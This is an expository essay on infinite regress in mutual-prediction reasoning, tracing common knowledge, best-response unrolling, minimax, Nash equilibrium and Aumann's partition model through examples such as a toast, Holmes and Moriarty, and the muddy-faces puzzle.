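# Infinite recursion in "I know that you know" reasoning

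## Why choices that depend on each other lead to endless nesting

When two people try to predict each other, each has to think about what the other is thinking, including what the other is thinking about them. This comes up constantly in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people do, and also in philosophy and computer science. People usually describe it with the phrase "I know that you know that I know", or as an infinite regress of expectations. The nesting can consist of knowledge or of choices. The two look similar when written out, but it is mostly nested choices that can leave someone unable to decide.

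### A cup between two people

Ann drinks from a cup in front of Bob. She sees him watching her, and he sees her watching him. Several things are then true:

1. Bob knows that Ann drank.
2. Ann knows that Bob knows that she drank.
3. Bob knows that Ann knows that he knows that she drank.
4. Ann knows that Bob knows that she knows that he knows that she drank.

The number in front of each line is its *order*, meaning how many minds are nested in it. Beliefs also have orders. A person who believes "it is raining" has a belief of order one, and a person who believes "you believe it is raining" has one of order two.

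No line on this list can be the last. If line 4 were the last, Ann would know something about Bob without Bob knowing that she knows it. But Ann worked out line 4 from the scene itself, a cup and two people with their eyes open. Bob sees the same scene and can work out whatever Ann can, so he gets line 5. The same step leads from line 5 to line 6, and so on without end. This assumes that each of them can draw the conclusions the other draws, and that this too is plain to both. If Bob had watched through a window and Ann had never looked up, the list would end at line 1.

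The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives an example similar to the cup. A waiter spills gravy on a guest's white gown, she glares at him, and he says that it was his fault. Both of them already knew that, but now she also knows that he knows it. If each also knows that the other can follow this inference, the apology creates a fourth order of knowledge, in which she knows that he knows that she knows that he knows he was at fault. Game theorists call a fact *common knowledge* when everyone knows it at every order, a notion that was formally defined in the late 1960s. *Mutual knowledge* is much weaker, because it only requires that everyone knows the fact, even if each person believes that nobody else does.

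### From knowing to choosing

Now suppose Ann and Bob each have a glass and someone proposes a toast. They decide at the same moment whether to drink, without seeing the other's choice. If both drink, each gets 2. Someone who drinks alone gets −3, because it is embarrassing, and someone who abstains gets 0 whatever the other does. An agent's *evaluation function* is the rule that assigns these scores to outcomes. This one depends only on who drinks, but an evaluation function can also take other people's beliefs as inputs, for instance if Ann cares what Bob will think of her for not drinking.

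Suppose Ann thinks Bob will drink with probability *p*. Drinking then earns her an average of 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3, which is zero at *p* = 0.6. So she drinks if she thinks Bob is at least 60% likely to drink, and abstains otherwise. (At exactly 60% the two options tie, and the rule here is that she drinks.) An agent's *best response* is the action that scores highest given what the agent expects others to do. *Nash Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter (Osborne, 2004), gives a formal definition: an action *a* is a best response to the others' actions if *u*(*a*, others) ≥ *u*(*a′*, others) for every action *a′* available to the player, where *u* is the player's payoff. Ann's *choice function* is the whole rule that takes her expectation and returns her action.

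Nothing is circular so far. Put 0.7 into Ann's choice function and it returns "drink". The difficulty is where the 0.7 comes from. If Ann wants to work it out from what she knows about Bob, she has to run Bob's choice function, and that needs Bob's expectation about Ann. Written as two procedures:

```
ann():
    p = chance that bob() returns "drink"
    if p >= 0.6, return "drink"; otherwise return "abstain"

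bob():
    q = chance that ann() returns "drink"
    if q >= 0.6, return "drink"; otherwise return "abstain"
```

Running `ann` means running `bob`, which starts by running `ann`. Programmers often write procedures that call themselves. The factorial of 5 is 5 times the factorial of 4, which is 4 times the factorial of 3, and so on down to the factorial of 0, which is defined as 1. This definition is the *base case*, and the computation ends because each call uses a smaller number until it reaches 0. `ann` and `bob` have no base case. The second call to `ann` is the same as the first, so a computer would keep making calls until it ran out of memory.

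Ann and Bob want the same thing here, so the nesting can arise without a conflict of interests. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in 1960 with a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each spouse goes, in his words, "wherever the first predicts the second to predict the first to go". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common knowledge works through the case. Robert should go to the second floor only if he is confident enough that Liz will. She has reason to go there only if she is confident enough that he will, so he needs to be confident about her confidence. She then needs a fourth-order expectation, he needs a fifth-order one, and so on.

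It matters that neither of them sees the other's move before choosing. The same entry retells David Hume's 1740 story about two farmers, here called Fiona and Alan, who each need help with the harvest. Alan's corn ripens first, so Fiona has to decide whether to help him before he decides whether to help her. By the time Alan chooses, he knows whether she helped, so he has nothing left to predict, and he gains nothing by working in her field. Fiona foresees this and stays at home, and both lose part of their crop. The reasoning ends after two steps. Longer sequences of moves require deeper nesting. In the centipede, a game with four moves, Alan ends the game at once, and both players leave with 1 when they could have had 3. To reach that decision, he has to think about what Fiona will think he would do if she let the game go on. The reasoning still ends, because whoever moves last can simply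 pick the better payoff.

### Can Ann just pick a number?

One reply is that Ann should treat Bob's choice as she treats the weather. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote in 1996 that other people's acts are "just facts about an uncertain world", on a level with chance events and natural disasters (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, 2015). Ann has some degree of belief that Bob will drink, just as she does that it will rain, and she acts on both. Kadane and Larkey argued in 1982 that in a game people play only once, a player who has an opinion about his opponent's behaviour can ignore all his other opinions.

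This seems right as a claim about the choice function, since its only input is a single number. It is less helpful about how to get a good number. Stalnaker himself has players predict what the others will do from their beliefs about each other's preferences and rationality, and once Ann does that, she is running `bob` again.

Osborne gets the number from experience, assuming that each player has played the game many times against changing opponents from a large population and so knows what a typical opponent does. This experience provides a base case from outside the game. The assumption is reasonable for buyers and sellers in a busy market, but it doesn't help two people at their first toast. Relying on experience can also fail when the other side remembers too, as in a story from Scientific American's *Game Theory vs. Ordinary Decision Theory*. Monkeys steal a hat seller's hats and carry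 them up a tree. He throws his own hat on the ground, they imitate him, and he collects all the hats. Fifty years later, monkeys steal his grandson's hats under the same tree. The grandson remembers the story and throws down his own hat, but a monkey climbs down, takes it, slaps him and asks if he thinks he's the only one with a grandfather.

### What happens when the calls are unrolled

Ann can supply a base case by guessing the result of the innermost call and working outwards from there, which programmers would call unrolling the recursion to a fixed depth. If her answer hardly changes when she places the guess deeper or makes a different guess, the missing base case does no harm. Whether this happens depends on the game, as two more games show.

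In the pouring game, Ann and Bob each pour themselves a drink, and each wants to pour 2 cl plus half of what the other pours. The game has the same mathematical form as Osborne's example of two people putting effort into a relationship. In that example, a person who puts in effort *a* gets a payoff of *a*(*c* + *b* − *a*), where *b* is the other person's effort and *c* is a positive constant. The best response is ½(*c* + *b*), which gives the pouring rule when *c* is 4.

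In the two-cup game, one player secretly poisons one of two cups and the other picks a cup to drink from. The poisoner wants the two choices to match and the drinker wants them to differ. This is the textbook game of matching pennies, with cups in place of coins.

Each column below starts from a guess at step 0. Every later entry is one player's best response to the entry above it, and the players take turns.

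| Step | Pouring (cl) | Toast, guess "drinks" | Toast, guess "abstains" | Two cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | drink | abstain | poisoner: left |
| 1 | 2 | drink | abstain | drinker: right |
| 2 | 3 | drink | abstain | poisoner: right |
| 3 | 3.5 | drink | abstain | drinker: left |
| 4 | 3.75 | drink | abstain | poisoner: left |
| 5 | 3.875 | drink | abstain | drinker: right |

In the pouring game, the answers approach 4 cl from any starting guess, because each step halves the distance to 4. Starting from 20 cl, they run 12, 8, 6, 5 and so on towards 4. If the other person pours 4, the rule returns 4, which makes 4 a *fixed point*, a value that a rule returns unchanged. So Ann doesn't have to work through the levels, because she can find the answer by solving *x* = 2 + *x*/2.

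In the toast example, further reasoning never changes the answer. If Ann starts with a guess of 60% or more, she concludes "drink" at every depth, and if she starts with a lower guess, she concludes "abstain". Both answers are fixed points, and thinking more deeply can't tell her which one applies because her conclusion only reflects her starting guess. Osborne's version is the stag hunt, based on a passage by Jean-Jacques Rousseau from 1755. Hunters catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and be sure of a hare. With weapons in place of hares, the game models two countries that would both prefer to stay unarmed but are afraid of being the only one unarmed.

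With two cups, the answers repeat every four steps. A drinker who reasons five steps deep takes the same cup as one who reasons a single step, and one who reasons three steps deep takes the other. The best-known example is a scene in *The Princess Bride*, which Gallagher quotes at length in *Can you out-Vizzini your partner or friend in a Battle of Wits?* The villain Vizzini has to choose between two goblets. He argues that only a great fool would reach for what he was given, and that he is no fool, so he rejects one goblet. Then he notices that his opponent must have counted on this, and rejects the other. No pair of definite choices is stable in this game, so game theorists let the players randomize.

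### A rule for straight-line responses

Suppose best responses are linear, so that Ann's is a constant plus *s* times Bob's action, and Bob's is a constant plus *t* times Ann's. If the guess about Ann's action is wrong by 1 cl, Bob's response is off by *t* cl, and Ann's response to that is off by *st* cl. Each further round multiplies the error by *st* again, so the error dies away and the unrolling settles exactly when *st* is between −1 and 1.

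In the pouring game the product is ½ × ½ = ¼. One slope can be well above 1 as long as the product stays below 1. With slopes of 3 and 0.2, for example, the product is 0.6 and the process still settles. If both people instead want twice what the other pours, less 2 cl, the product is 4. There is still a fixed point at 2 cl, but unrolling never reaches it from any other starting guess. A guess of 2.1 leads to 2.2, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.6, further away each time.

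The two-cup game is on the boundary. With the cups labeled +1 and −1, the poisoner's slope is 1 and the drinker's is −1, so their product is −1. The error keeps its size but changes sign every two steps, which is why the guess returns to its starting value after four. The rule does not cover the toast, where the response jumps at 60% and has no single slope. For smoothly curved responses, the slopes at a fixed point show only what happens to guesses that start near it.

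*Linearly Coupled Communication Games* (2009) extends the product rule to any number of users in a communication system. It uses a matrix, the Jacobian, whose entries measure how strongly each user's response reacts to each user's action. Repeated responding converges if and only if all the eigenvalues of that matrix (roughly, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks errors) have magnitude less than 1. With two players who react only to each other, the eigenvalues are plus and minus the square root of *st*, so the condition reduces to the product rule.

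Nobody has counted how often real situations loop like the two cups, but games with random payoffs give a baseline. If each player has finitely many actions, a sequence of best responses must eventually return to a position it has already visited, so it ends at a fixed point or in a loop. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, generated random two-player games and looked for loops. When each player had two actions and their payoffs were unrelated, about 85% of the games had no loops. When each player had ten actions and their interests were strongly opposed (a correlation of −0.7 between their payoffs), only 2.7% had none.

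Pangallo and colleagues studied people who learn by playing repeatedly, so a step in their work is a move in time rather than a level of thought, though the arithmetic is the same. They simulated six learning rules, and the share of loops in a game's structure was a good predictor of how often each rule failed to settle (R² of at least 0.78 for each). Random payoffs are not a sample of the games people play, and Pangallo and colleagues present them only as a null model. Given those figures, I would still be surprised if loops were rare in complicated contests.

 

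Some of these cycles hold players, while others break down at the slightest disturbance. Lloyd Shapley studied these cycles in 1964, and *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives a way to compute which ones are stable. The method covers best-response dynamics and the replicator dynamic, a rule from biology under which successful strategies spread.

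### When a regress does harm

Philosophers have terms for the difference between the cup and the toast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines an infinite regress as a series with a first member and no last one, in which each member leads to the next. Many such series are harmless. For example, every natural number has a successor, so the numbers never end, but this causes no problem in arithmetic.

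A regress is *vicious* when it fails to deliver something it had to deliver, and whether it fails depends largely on the direction of dependence. An object, the set that contains it, the set that contains that set, and so on form an endless series, but each member depends on the one before, and the first depends on none of the later ones. In another series, a woman borrows a bag of sugar from a neighbour, who borrowed it from another neighbour, and so on. Each loan is possible only if the next neighbour in the chain had sugar, so if the chain never ends, nobody ever had any to lend.

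The list of knowledge about the cup is built like the sets. Line 1,000 is true because of the scene at the table, and neither Ann nor Bob has to reach it before they can act. The philosopher Daniel Nolan has argued, about a different regress, that an endless series of descriptions is no cause for worry if a single state of affairs makes them all true. That fits the cup well, assuming that knowing something means being able to work it out. If knowledge instead requires an actual thought in someone's head, line 1,000 is false of any human being and the list stops early, but Ann and Bob can still act.

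The calls between `ann` and `bob` have the same structure as the loans, and Ann needs a result before the glasses go up. The pouring game also has this structure, but it is harmless because every guess leads to 4. So the direction of dependence alone doesn't determine whether a regress of choices is harmful. The regress is harmless if the players can get a single answer from it without already having that answer. The other two games fail this test in different ways.

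The philosopher Ricki Bliss holds that an endless chain can explain each of its members by the next and still leave unexplained why any member has the property in question. In the toast, Ann drinks because she expects Bob to drink, and he drinks because he expects her to. The same reasoning would work equally well if they both abstained, so nothing in the chain explains why they drink instead. With the two cups, the links contradict each other because the poisoner picks the left cup at one depth and the right cup two levels further down, although this is meant to be one person making one choice.

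In the toast, a small fact from outside the reasoning is enough to end the nesting, such as that guests have always drunk when the host raises his glass. The same kind of fact doesn't help with the two cups, because once the drinker learns which cup the poisoner expects him to take, he has a reason to take the other one.

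## 1928 to 1950: Holmes, Moriarty and equilibrium

Writers described this kind of nesting long before mathematicians did. In Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter" (1844), the detective Dupin tells of a schoolboy who wins everyone's marbles at odd or even, a game in which one player hides some marbles in his hand and the other guesses whether the number is odd or even. The boy judges how clever his opponent is. A simple opponent who has just won with an even number will switch to odd, so the boy guesses odd. A slightly cleverer one will think of switching, decide that this is too obvious and stay with even, so the boy guesses even. Kadane (2009), in *Bayesian Thought in Early Modern Detective Stories*, finds Dupin's ideas very similar to Bayesian game theory, in which a player puts probabilities on what the opponent will do and acts on them. The boy's method works while he can reason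 one step further than his opponent, but it gives him no basis for a guess against a boy who is equally good at it.

John Maynard Keynes gave an example with many players in 1936. A newspaper prints a hundred photographs and asks readers to pick the six prettiest faces, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average choice. Because everyone is trying to guess the average, readers have to predict one another's guesses instead of picking the faces they like best, or even the ones they think others like best. Keynes thought professional investors were in this position, and that some of them reasoned to the fourth or fifth degree or beyond.

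### Morgenstern's paradox

The economist Oskar Morgenstern turned the problem into an objection to economic theory, using an example from Arthur Conan Doyle's "The Final Problem". Sherlock Holmes takes a train from London to Dover, hoping to escape to the Continent, and as it pulls out he sees his enemy Professor Moriarty on the platform. Moriarty can hire a special train and overtake him. The only stop on the way is Canterbury, and if both men get off at the same station, Moriarty will kill Holmes. Moriarty can foresee that Holmes wants to go to Dover, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury, but Moriarty can foresee that too.

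Morgenstern used the story in a 1928 book on economic forecasting and again in a 1935 article, which he wrote while running the Austrian Institute for Business Cycle Research. If people learn of a prediction about themselves, or work it out, they may act differently and make it wrong. This was a problem for theories that assume everyone in an economy has perfect foresight. Each person's future depends on what the others do, so perfect foresight would have to cover everyone else's foresight as well. Uneasy Money's *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017), a blog post on the dispute, quotes Morgenstern's description of "an endless chain of reciprocally conjectural reactions and counter-reactions". Morgenstern thought the chain got worse with more than two people, as in any market.

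He concluded that only an arbitrary decision, never knowledge, can break the chain. But the other people would have to foresee that decision too, so the paradox comes back. He therefore considered unlimited foresight incompatible with economic equilibrium.

### Letting chance decide

In *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"), published in the same year as Morgenstern's book, the mathematician John von Neumann (1928) proved a theorem that applies to Holmes's problem. It covers two-player *zero-sum* games, in which one player gains whatever the other loses. The French mathematician Émile Borel had studied such games in notes from the 1920s but had not managed to prove the general result.

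Von Neumann and Morgenstern later wrote *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) together, and they worked through the train story in it. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, reproduces their payoffs to Moriarty, which Holmes wants to keep as low as possible:

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes stops at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty goes to Dover** | 100 | 0 |
| **Moriarty stops at Canterbury** | −50 | 100 |

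Moriarty gets 100 if he catches Holmes and −50 if Holmes reaches the Continent. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover, Moriarty gets 0, because Holmes survives but is still in England.

If each man has to settle on one station, Moriarty can guarantee himself at least 0 by going to Dover, whereas he risks −50 at Canterbury. Holmes can't be sure of keeping Moriarty's payoff below 100, because he dies at either station if Moriarty guesses right. Whether the result is nearer 0 or 100 depends on which man predicts the other's choice, which brings back the endless chain of predictions.

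Von Neumann's way out is a *mixed strategy*. The player chooses probabilities and lets chance pick the action. Let Moriarty go to Dover with probability *m*. His average payoff is then:

- 100*m* − 50(1 − *m*) = 150*m* − 50 if Holmes goes to Dover
- 0*m* + 100(1 − *m*) = 100 − 100*m* if Holmes stops at Canterbury

Raising *m* increases Moriarty's average payoff in one case and lowers it in the other, so his worst-case average is highest when the two averages are equal. Setting them equal gives 250*m* = 150, or *m* = 3/5, and he then averages 40 whatever Holmes does.

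Now let Holmes go to Dover with probability *h*. Moriarty averages 100*h* if he goes to Dover and −50*h* + 100(1 − *h*) = 100 − 150*h* if he stops at Canterbury. These are equal at *h* = 2/5, and Moriarty again averages 40 either way. So Moriarty can guarantee himself 40, and Holmes can make sure that he gets no more than 40. The gap between 0 and 100 has closed. Von Neumann proved that it always closes in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. This is the *minimax theorem*, and with *V* for Moriarty's average payoff it reads:

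max over *m* of (min over *h* of *V*) = min over *h* of (max over *m* of *V*)

The two men meet at Dover with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 24% and at Canterbury with probability 2/5 × 3/5 = 24%, so Moriarty catches Holmes 48% of the time. Holmes reaches the Continent 16% of the time. In the remaining 36% of cases, he gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover, as in Conan Doyle's story.

In a footnote, von Neumann and Morgenstern remark that Holmes is "as good as" 48% dead when the train leaves London. Carter finds this extraordinary from the founders of the theory, because 48% is the probability of death before the journey, and Holmes will end up either dead or alive. He is right, though the line reads like a joke. I find it odder that von Neumann and Morgenstern say the odds favour Moriarty, who fails to catch Holmes more often than not. His average payoff of 40 does favour him,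 but it depends on numbers they made up.

Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* also points out that the payoffs are subjective. If Moriarty lost 100 instead of 50 when Holmes escaped to the Continent, then by the same calculation Moriarty would go to Dover with probability 2/3 and Holmes with probability 1/3, and Holmes would die 44% of the time. The risk hardly changes, but Holmes now goes to Dover less often because Moriarty guards it more closely, even though reaching it safely is worth more to Holmes.

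This largely answers Morgenstern, who had said that the other side would have to foresee any arbitrary decision that broke the chain. Holmes does no worse if Moriarty foresees his decision to go to Dover with probability 2/5, and Holmes could even announce it. Neither man would gain from another level of reasoning. But Morgenstern was right that neither can foresee what the other will actually do, since that depends on a random draw.

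### Nash's condition

Von Neumann's solution is based on the payoff each player can guarantee, which makes sense when the other player gains from hurting you. It is a bad guide to the toast, where Ann and Bob both do best if they both drink. Ann can be sure of avoiding a loss only by abstaining. If they both abstain, they each get 0 instead of the 2 they would have got by both drinking.

*Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) covers games with any finite number of players and any payoffs. Nash asked which strategies are consistent with each other, setting aside the unrolling. He considered lists that give each player one strategy, pure or mixed. One list *counters* another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. An *equilibrium point*, now called a Nash equilibrium, is a list that counters itself. It is a fixed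 point, as 4 cl was in the pouring game.

To prove that one always exists, Nash considered the rule that takes each list to the set of all lists that counter it. The rule has to return a set because of ties. If a player's actions are equally good, every way of mixing them is equally good too. Nash then used a theorem of the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani. Roughly, it covers rules that take each point of a closed, bounded region without dents or holes to a set of points in the same region. Some point must belong to its own set if the rule meets two conditions:

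- **Each set is convex**, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. This holds because a mixture of best responses is itself a best response.
- **The rule has a closed graph.** If a sequence of lists approaches a limit, and lists that counter them approach a limit too, then the second limit counters the first. This holds because average payoffs change smoothly with the probabilities.

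The possible lists of mixed strategies form a region of the right kind, so every finite game has at least one equilibrium. Nash also noted that for two-player zero-sum games, the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to von Neumann's theorem.

With the two cups, the only equilibrium is for the poisoner to poison the left cup half the time and the drinker to pick it half the time. Each is then indifferent between the cups, so neither can do better by changing. If both players had to break ties by a fixed rule, as Ann does when she drinks at exactly 60%, they would always make definite choices and this game would have no fixed point.

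The toast has three equilibria: both people drink, both abstain, or each drinks with probability 0.6. The 0.6 comes from the same calculation as Holmes's 2/5. In 1951, Nash showed that players in equilibrium use an action only if no other action would do better, so a player who mixes two actions must expect the same payoff from both.

### What a fixed point leaves open

The equilibrium reply to Morgenstern is that he asked for too much foresight. In *Economics and Knowledge* (1937), Friedrich Hayek observed that several attempts to extend equilibrium analysis had centered on the question of foresight, and he distinguished perfect foresight from correct foresight. People with perfect foresight could predict anything, including each other's reasoning. Correct foresight only requires that the expectations people happen to have turn out right. Nash's theorem shows that some set of expectations,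 expressed as probabilities, always fits together in this way.

I think this answers the charge of contradiction, but Ann can work out all three equilibria of the toast and still not know what to expect or whether to raise her glass. The two cups have only one equilibrium, but unrolling from a definite guess never reaches it.

Mixed equilibria raise a further problem. If Bob drinks with probability 0.6, Ann does equally well by always drinking, never drinking or anything in between, so it is unclear why she would choose 0.6. Holmes has a reason to randomize, because it protects him if Moriarty is good at guessing. Randomizing doesn't protect Ann in this way. If she drinks with probability 0.6 and Bob abstains after all, she loses 1.8 on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that game theorists disagree about whether players really randomize. The probabilities may instead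 describe how unsure other people are about what a player will do.

### What the players have to know

On that second reading, Ann either drinks or abstains, and 0.6 is Bob's degree of belief that she will drink. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, used this reading to work out what players must know for an equilibrium to follow. They call a player's probabilities about the others' actions a *conjecture*. In their paper, a player is *rational* if they do what is best given their beliefs, and *knows* something if they give it probability 1.

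They first observe that if every player is rational and knows both their own payoffs and what the others will do, their actions form an equilibrium, because each is a best response to the rest. No player needs to know what the others know. In one of their examples, two players get 2 each if both choose one action and 1 each if both choose another. Both choose the action with the lower payoff, and each is certain that the other will. They are in equilibrium even though one of them thinks it 50% likely that the other is choosing irrationally.

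Usually players don't know each other's actions. For two players, Aumann and Brandenburger proved that their conjectures about each other's actions form an equilibrium if both know the payoffs, the other's conjecture and that the other is rational. In the toast, suppose Ann thinks Bob is 80% likely to drink, and he knows this. Since 80% is above her threshold of 60%, he is certain that she will drink. If she knows that he is certain and that he is rational, she is certain that he will drink too, which contradicts her 80% estimate. The only pairs of conjectures that avoid such a contradiction are the three equilibria.

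This result needs only two levels. Ann has a conjecture about Bob, and Bob knows what it is. Aumann and Brandenburger mention the tempting idea that each player does their part because the other does, and so on forever, and they call its connection to common knowledge "murky". Aumann had written in 1987 that common knowledge underlies all of game theory, but he and Brandenburger took this back in the 1995 paper.

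But the result assumes the hardest part of Ann's problem is already solved, which was working out what to expect of Bob. Both players start with a conjecture about the other, and each knows the other's conjecture. Aumann and Brandenburger admit that this is a strong assumption. As an example of how it might hold, they describe a car buyer who knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her, though they don't want to make too much of the example. If the players know only that everyone is rational, they can rule out some actions, and the ones left are called *rationalizable*. At the toast, drinking and abstaining are both rationalizable.

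With three or more players, two levels are no longer enough. In another of their examples, two people play matching pennies while a third, Matt, chooses between a sure 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium the coins are independent, so the bet is worth 1.5 on average and Matt should take the sure 2. But he can think each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails and still believe, from what he has learned, that they will match 75% of the time. The bet is then worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. All three players are rational and know each other's conjectures. Aumann and Brandenburger show how to extend the example so that this knowledge holds to any finite order and the conjectures still don't form an equilibrium.

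Their theorem for three or more players therefore requires common knowledge of the conjectures. It also requires a *common prior*, which means that the players' probabilities differ only because they have different information.

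## 1967 to 1993: common knowledge and belief hierarchies in finite form

Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem for three or more players requires common knowledge, an endless list of statements about who knows what that nobody could check one by one. Between 1967 and 1993, philosophers, economists and mathematicians found ways to replace the list with a few conditions or a small table. Most of the early work was about knowledge, and later work extended it to beliefs held with some probability.

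### Reasons to believe

Philosophers usually credit the idea of common knowledge to David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969), and economists to Robert Aumann. Van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and Verbrugge (2009), in *Common Knowledge and Common Belief*, point out that the sociologist Morris Friedell described it earlier, in a 1967 technical report that he published in January 1969. Friedell was interested in eye contact. His main principle was "If B sees A look at B, then A sees B look at A", and he showed that, with a few simpler assumptions, it makes the presence of both people common knowledge. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer arrived at the idea independently in 1972 and defined it as an infinite list of conditions: for every chain of people in the group, however long, the first knows that the second knows, and so on to the last, who knows the fact.

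Lewis needed common knowledge to define convention. Suppose Liz and Robert, the couple in the department store, both go to the second floor because each expects the other to go there like an automaton. They meet, but Lewis doesn't call this a convention, because each is wrong about the other. Now suppose each rightly expects the other to choose rationally, but wrongly thinks the other sees them as an automaton. The mistake is now one order higher. A similar mistake could occur at any order, so Lewis required correct beliefs at every order.

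He saw that this asks too much of human beings, who can't hold infinitely many beliefs. He therefore wrote about what people have *reason to believe*, whether or not they ever form the belief. He also gave a short set of conditions that generates every line of the list. Applied to the cup, they concern the scene in which Ann drinks while she and Bob look at each other:

- Ann and Bob both have reason to believe that this scene is taking place.
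- The scene gives each of them reason to believe that they both have reason to believe this.
- The scene gives each of them reason to believe that Ann drank.
- Each has reason to think that the other draws the same conclusions from the scene.

The second and fourth conditions together imply each line of the list from the one before it, by the same reasoning that led from line 4 to line 5 in the first discussion of the cup.

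Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in law. A state prints its laws in a gazette that hardly anyone reads, and courts treat the laws as common knowledge because everyone could look them up.

Lewis later regretted the name, since people can have reason to believe something false. "Common reason to believe" would have been more accurate.

### Aumann's partitions

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, gave a definition that turns the question into a calculation. It starts with a set of *states*, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. For the cup, four are enough:

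| State | What happened | States Ann can't rule out | States Bob can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Ann drank openly in front of Bob | a | a |
| b | Ann drank while Bob watched unseen | b, c | b |
| c | Ann drank and nobody saw | b, c | c, d |
| d | Ann did not drink | d | c, d |

Ann can't tell b from c because in both she drinks and sees nobody. Bob can't tell c from d because he isn't there to see. Each person's information divides the states into groups called *cells*, which together form a *partition*. Ann's partition is {a}, {b, c}, {d}, and Bob's is {a}, {b}, {c, d}.

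An *event* is a set of states. "Ann drank" is the event {a, b, c}. A person knows an event in a given state if every state in their cell belongs to the event. This gives:

| Event | States in which it holds |
|---|---|
| Ann drank | a, b, c |
| Ann knows that she drank | a, b, c |
| Bob knows that she drank | a, b |
| Both know that she drank | a, b |
| Ann knows that both know | a |
| Bob knows that both know | a, b |
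| Both know that both know | a |

In state b, both people know that Ann drank, and Bob knows that they both know. Ann doesn't know this, because as far as she can tell the state might be c, in which Bob doesn't know that she drank. In state a, both know that both know. Another round of the calculation starts from {a} and returns {a}, so every later line of the list also holds in state a. Two rounds are therefore enough to settle the whole list. With finitely many states the calculation must stop, because each round either removes at least one state or changes nothing, and once a round changes nothing, no later round will.

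Aumann's definition replaces the rounds with a partition called the *meet*, formed by merging overlapping cells, whoever they belong to, until none overlap. Ann's {b, c} and Bob's {c, d} share state c, so they merge into {b, c, d}, while {a} stays on its own. An event is common knowledge in a state if it contains the whole merged cell around that state. It is therefore common knowledge in state a that Ann drank, because the cell is {a} and she drank in that state. This is not common knowledge in state b, because the cell {b, c, d} includes a state in which she did not drink.

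The merging reflects what people think about each other. In state b, Ann thinks c is possible, and in c, Bob would think d is possible. So Ann can't rule out that Bob can't rule out that she never drank.

An event is *self-evident* if everyone knows it whenever it happens. A fact is common knowledge exactly when a self-evident event that implies it has happened. The event {a} is self-evident, but {a, b} is not, because Ann doesn't know it in state b. The event {b, c, d} is also self-evident, so whenever Ann doesn't drink openly, it is common knowledge that she didn't drink openly, even if Bob doesn't know whether she drank.

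Lewis's public scene plays a similar but not identical part. People in Aumann's model know everything that follows from what they know, so they can't have a reason to reach line 1,000 without having reached it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cubitt and Sugden argued in 2003 that the two accounts can't be reconciled, because models built from states leave out Lewis's idea of one thing *indicating* another to a person. Sillari tried to reconcile them in 2005 by adding, for each person and state, the events the person is aware of. A person then actually believes an event has occurred only if she has reason to believe it and is aware of the event. This seems the right repair for applying Aumann's model to human minds, though it doesn't change the calculation for the cup.

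### Telling people what they already know

The partitions also explain how an announcement can be informative when everyone already knows its content. In a puzzle that the mathematician J. E. Littlewood published in an early form in 1953, people at a barbecue may have sauce on their faces, and each can see every face but their own. Suppose there are two diners, Cathy and Mark, and both are messy. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy and that he will keep ringing a bell until anyone messy has wiped their face. Neither diner moves at the first ring, but both reach for a napkin at the second.

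Each of them could see a messy face. But Cathy thought she might be clean, in which case Mark would have seen a clean face and thought that both might be clean. So the state in which both are clean was in the merged cell, even though both of them knew it was false. The cook's announcement removes that state. If only one of them had been messy, that person would have seen a clean face and wiped their own at the first ring. When neither does, they can also rule out the states with one messy face. With *k* messy diners, the same reasoning takes *k* rings.

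Van Ditmarsch and colleagues model public announcements in general as the removal of every state in which the announcement is false. What was announced then becomes common knowledge at once, without anyone having to reason through each order of knowledge. Statements that refer to the listeners' ignorance are an exception. If Alice is playing cards and announces "I am holding white, but you guys don't know it yet", the second half becomes false as soon as she has spoken.

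Aumann used the definition to prove a theorem about disagreement. If two people have a common prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal. The merged cell is made up of whole cells of Ann's. If it is common knowledge that her probability is *q*, then it is *q* in each of those cells, so the event's probability given the merged cell is also *q*. By the same argument, this probability equals Bob's probability *r*, so *q* = *r*.

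People can still disagree when their probabilities are not common knowledge. If each of the four states has a prior probability of 25% and the true state is b, Ann thinks it 50% likely that Bob saw her, and Bob is certain that he did. He knows her probability, but she doesn't know his, which would be zero in state c. If he tells her his probability, she can rule out c and they agree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that two people with a common prior who keep exchanging their probabilities will end up agreeing.

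### A definition that refers to itself

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues wrote their chapter as a conversation, in which a computer scientist offers a much shorter definition. A proposition is common knowledge if everybody knows it and everybody knows that it is common knowledge. A philosopher objects that this is circular. The computer scientist replies with a one-line program in the language Haskell:

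```
zeros = 0 : zeros
```

This defines `zeros` as a zero followed by `zeros`. Like `ann` and `bob`, it has no base case. But it produces a zero before it calls itself again, so you can get the first ten digits, whereas `ann` returns nothing until `bob` has returned. Computer scientists call definitions like `zeros` *co-recursive*.

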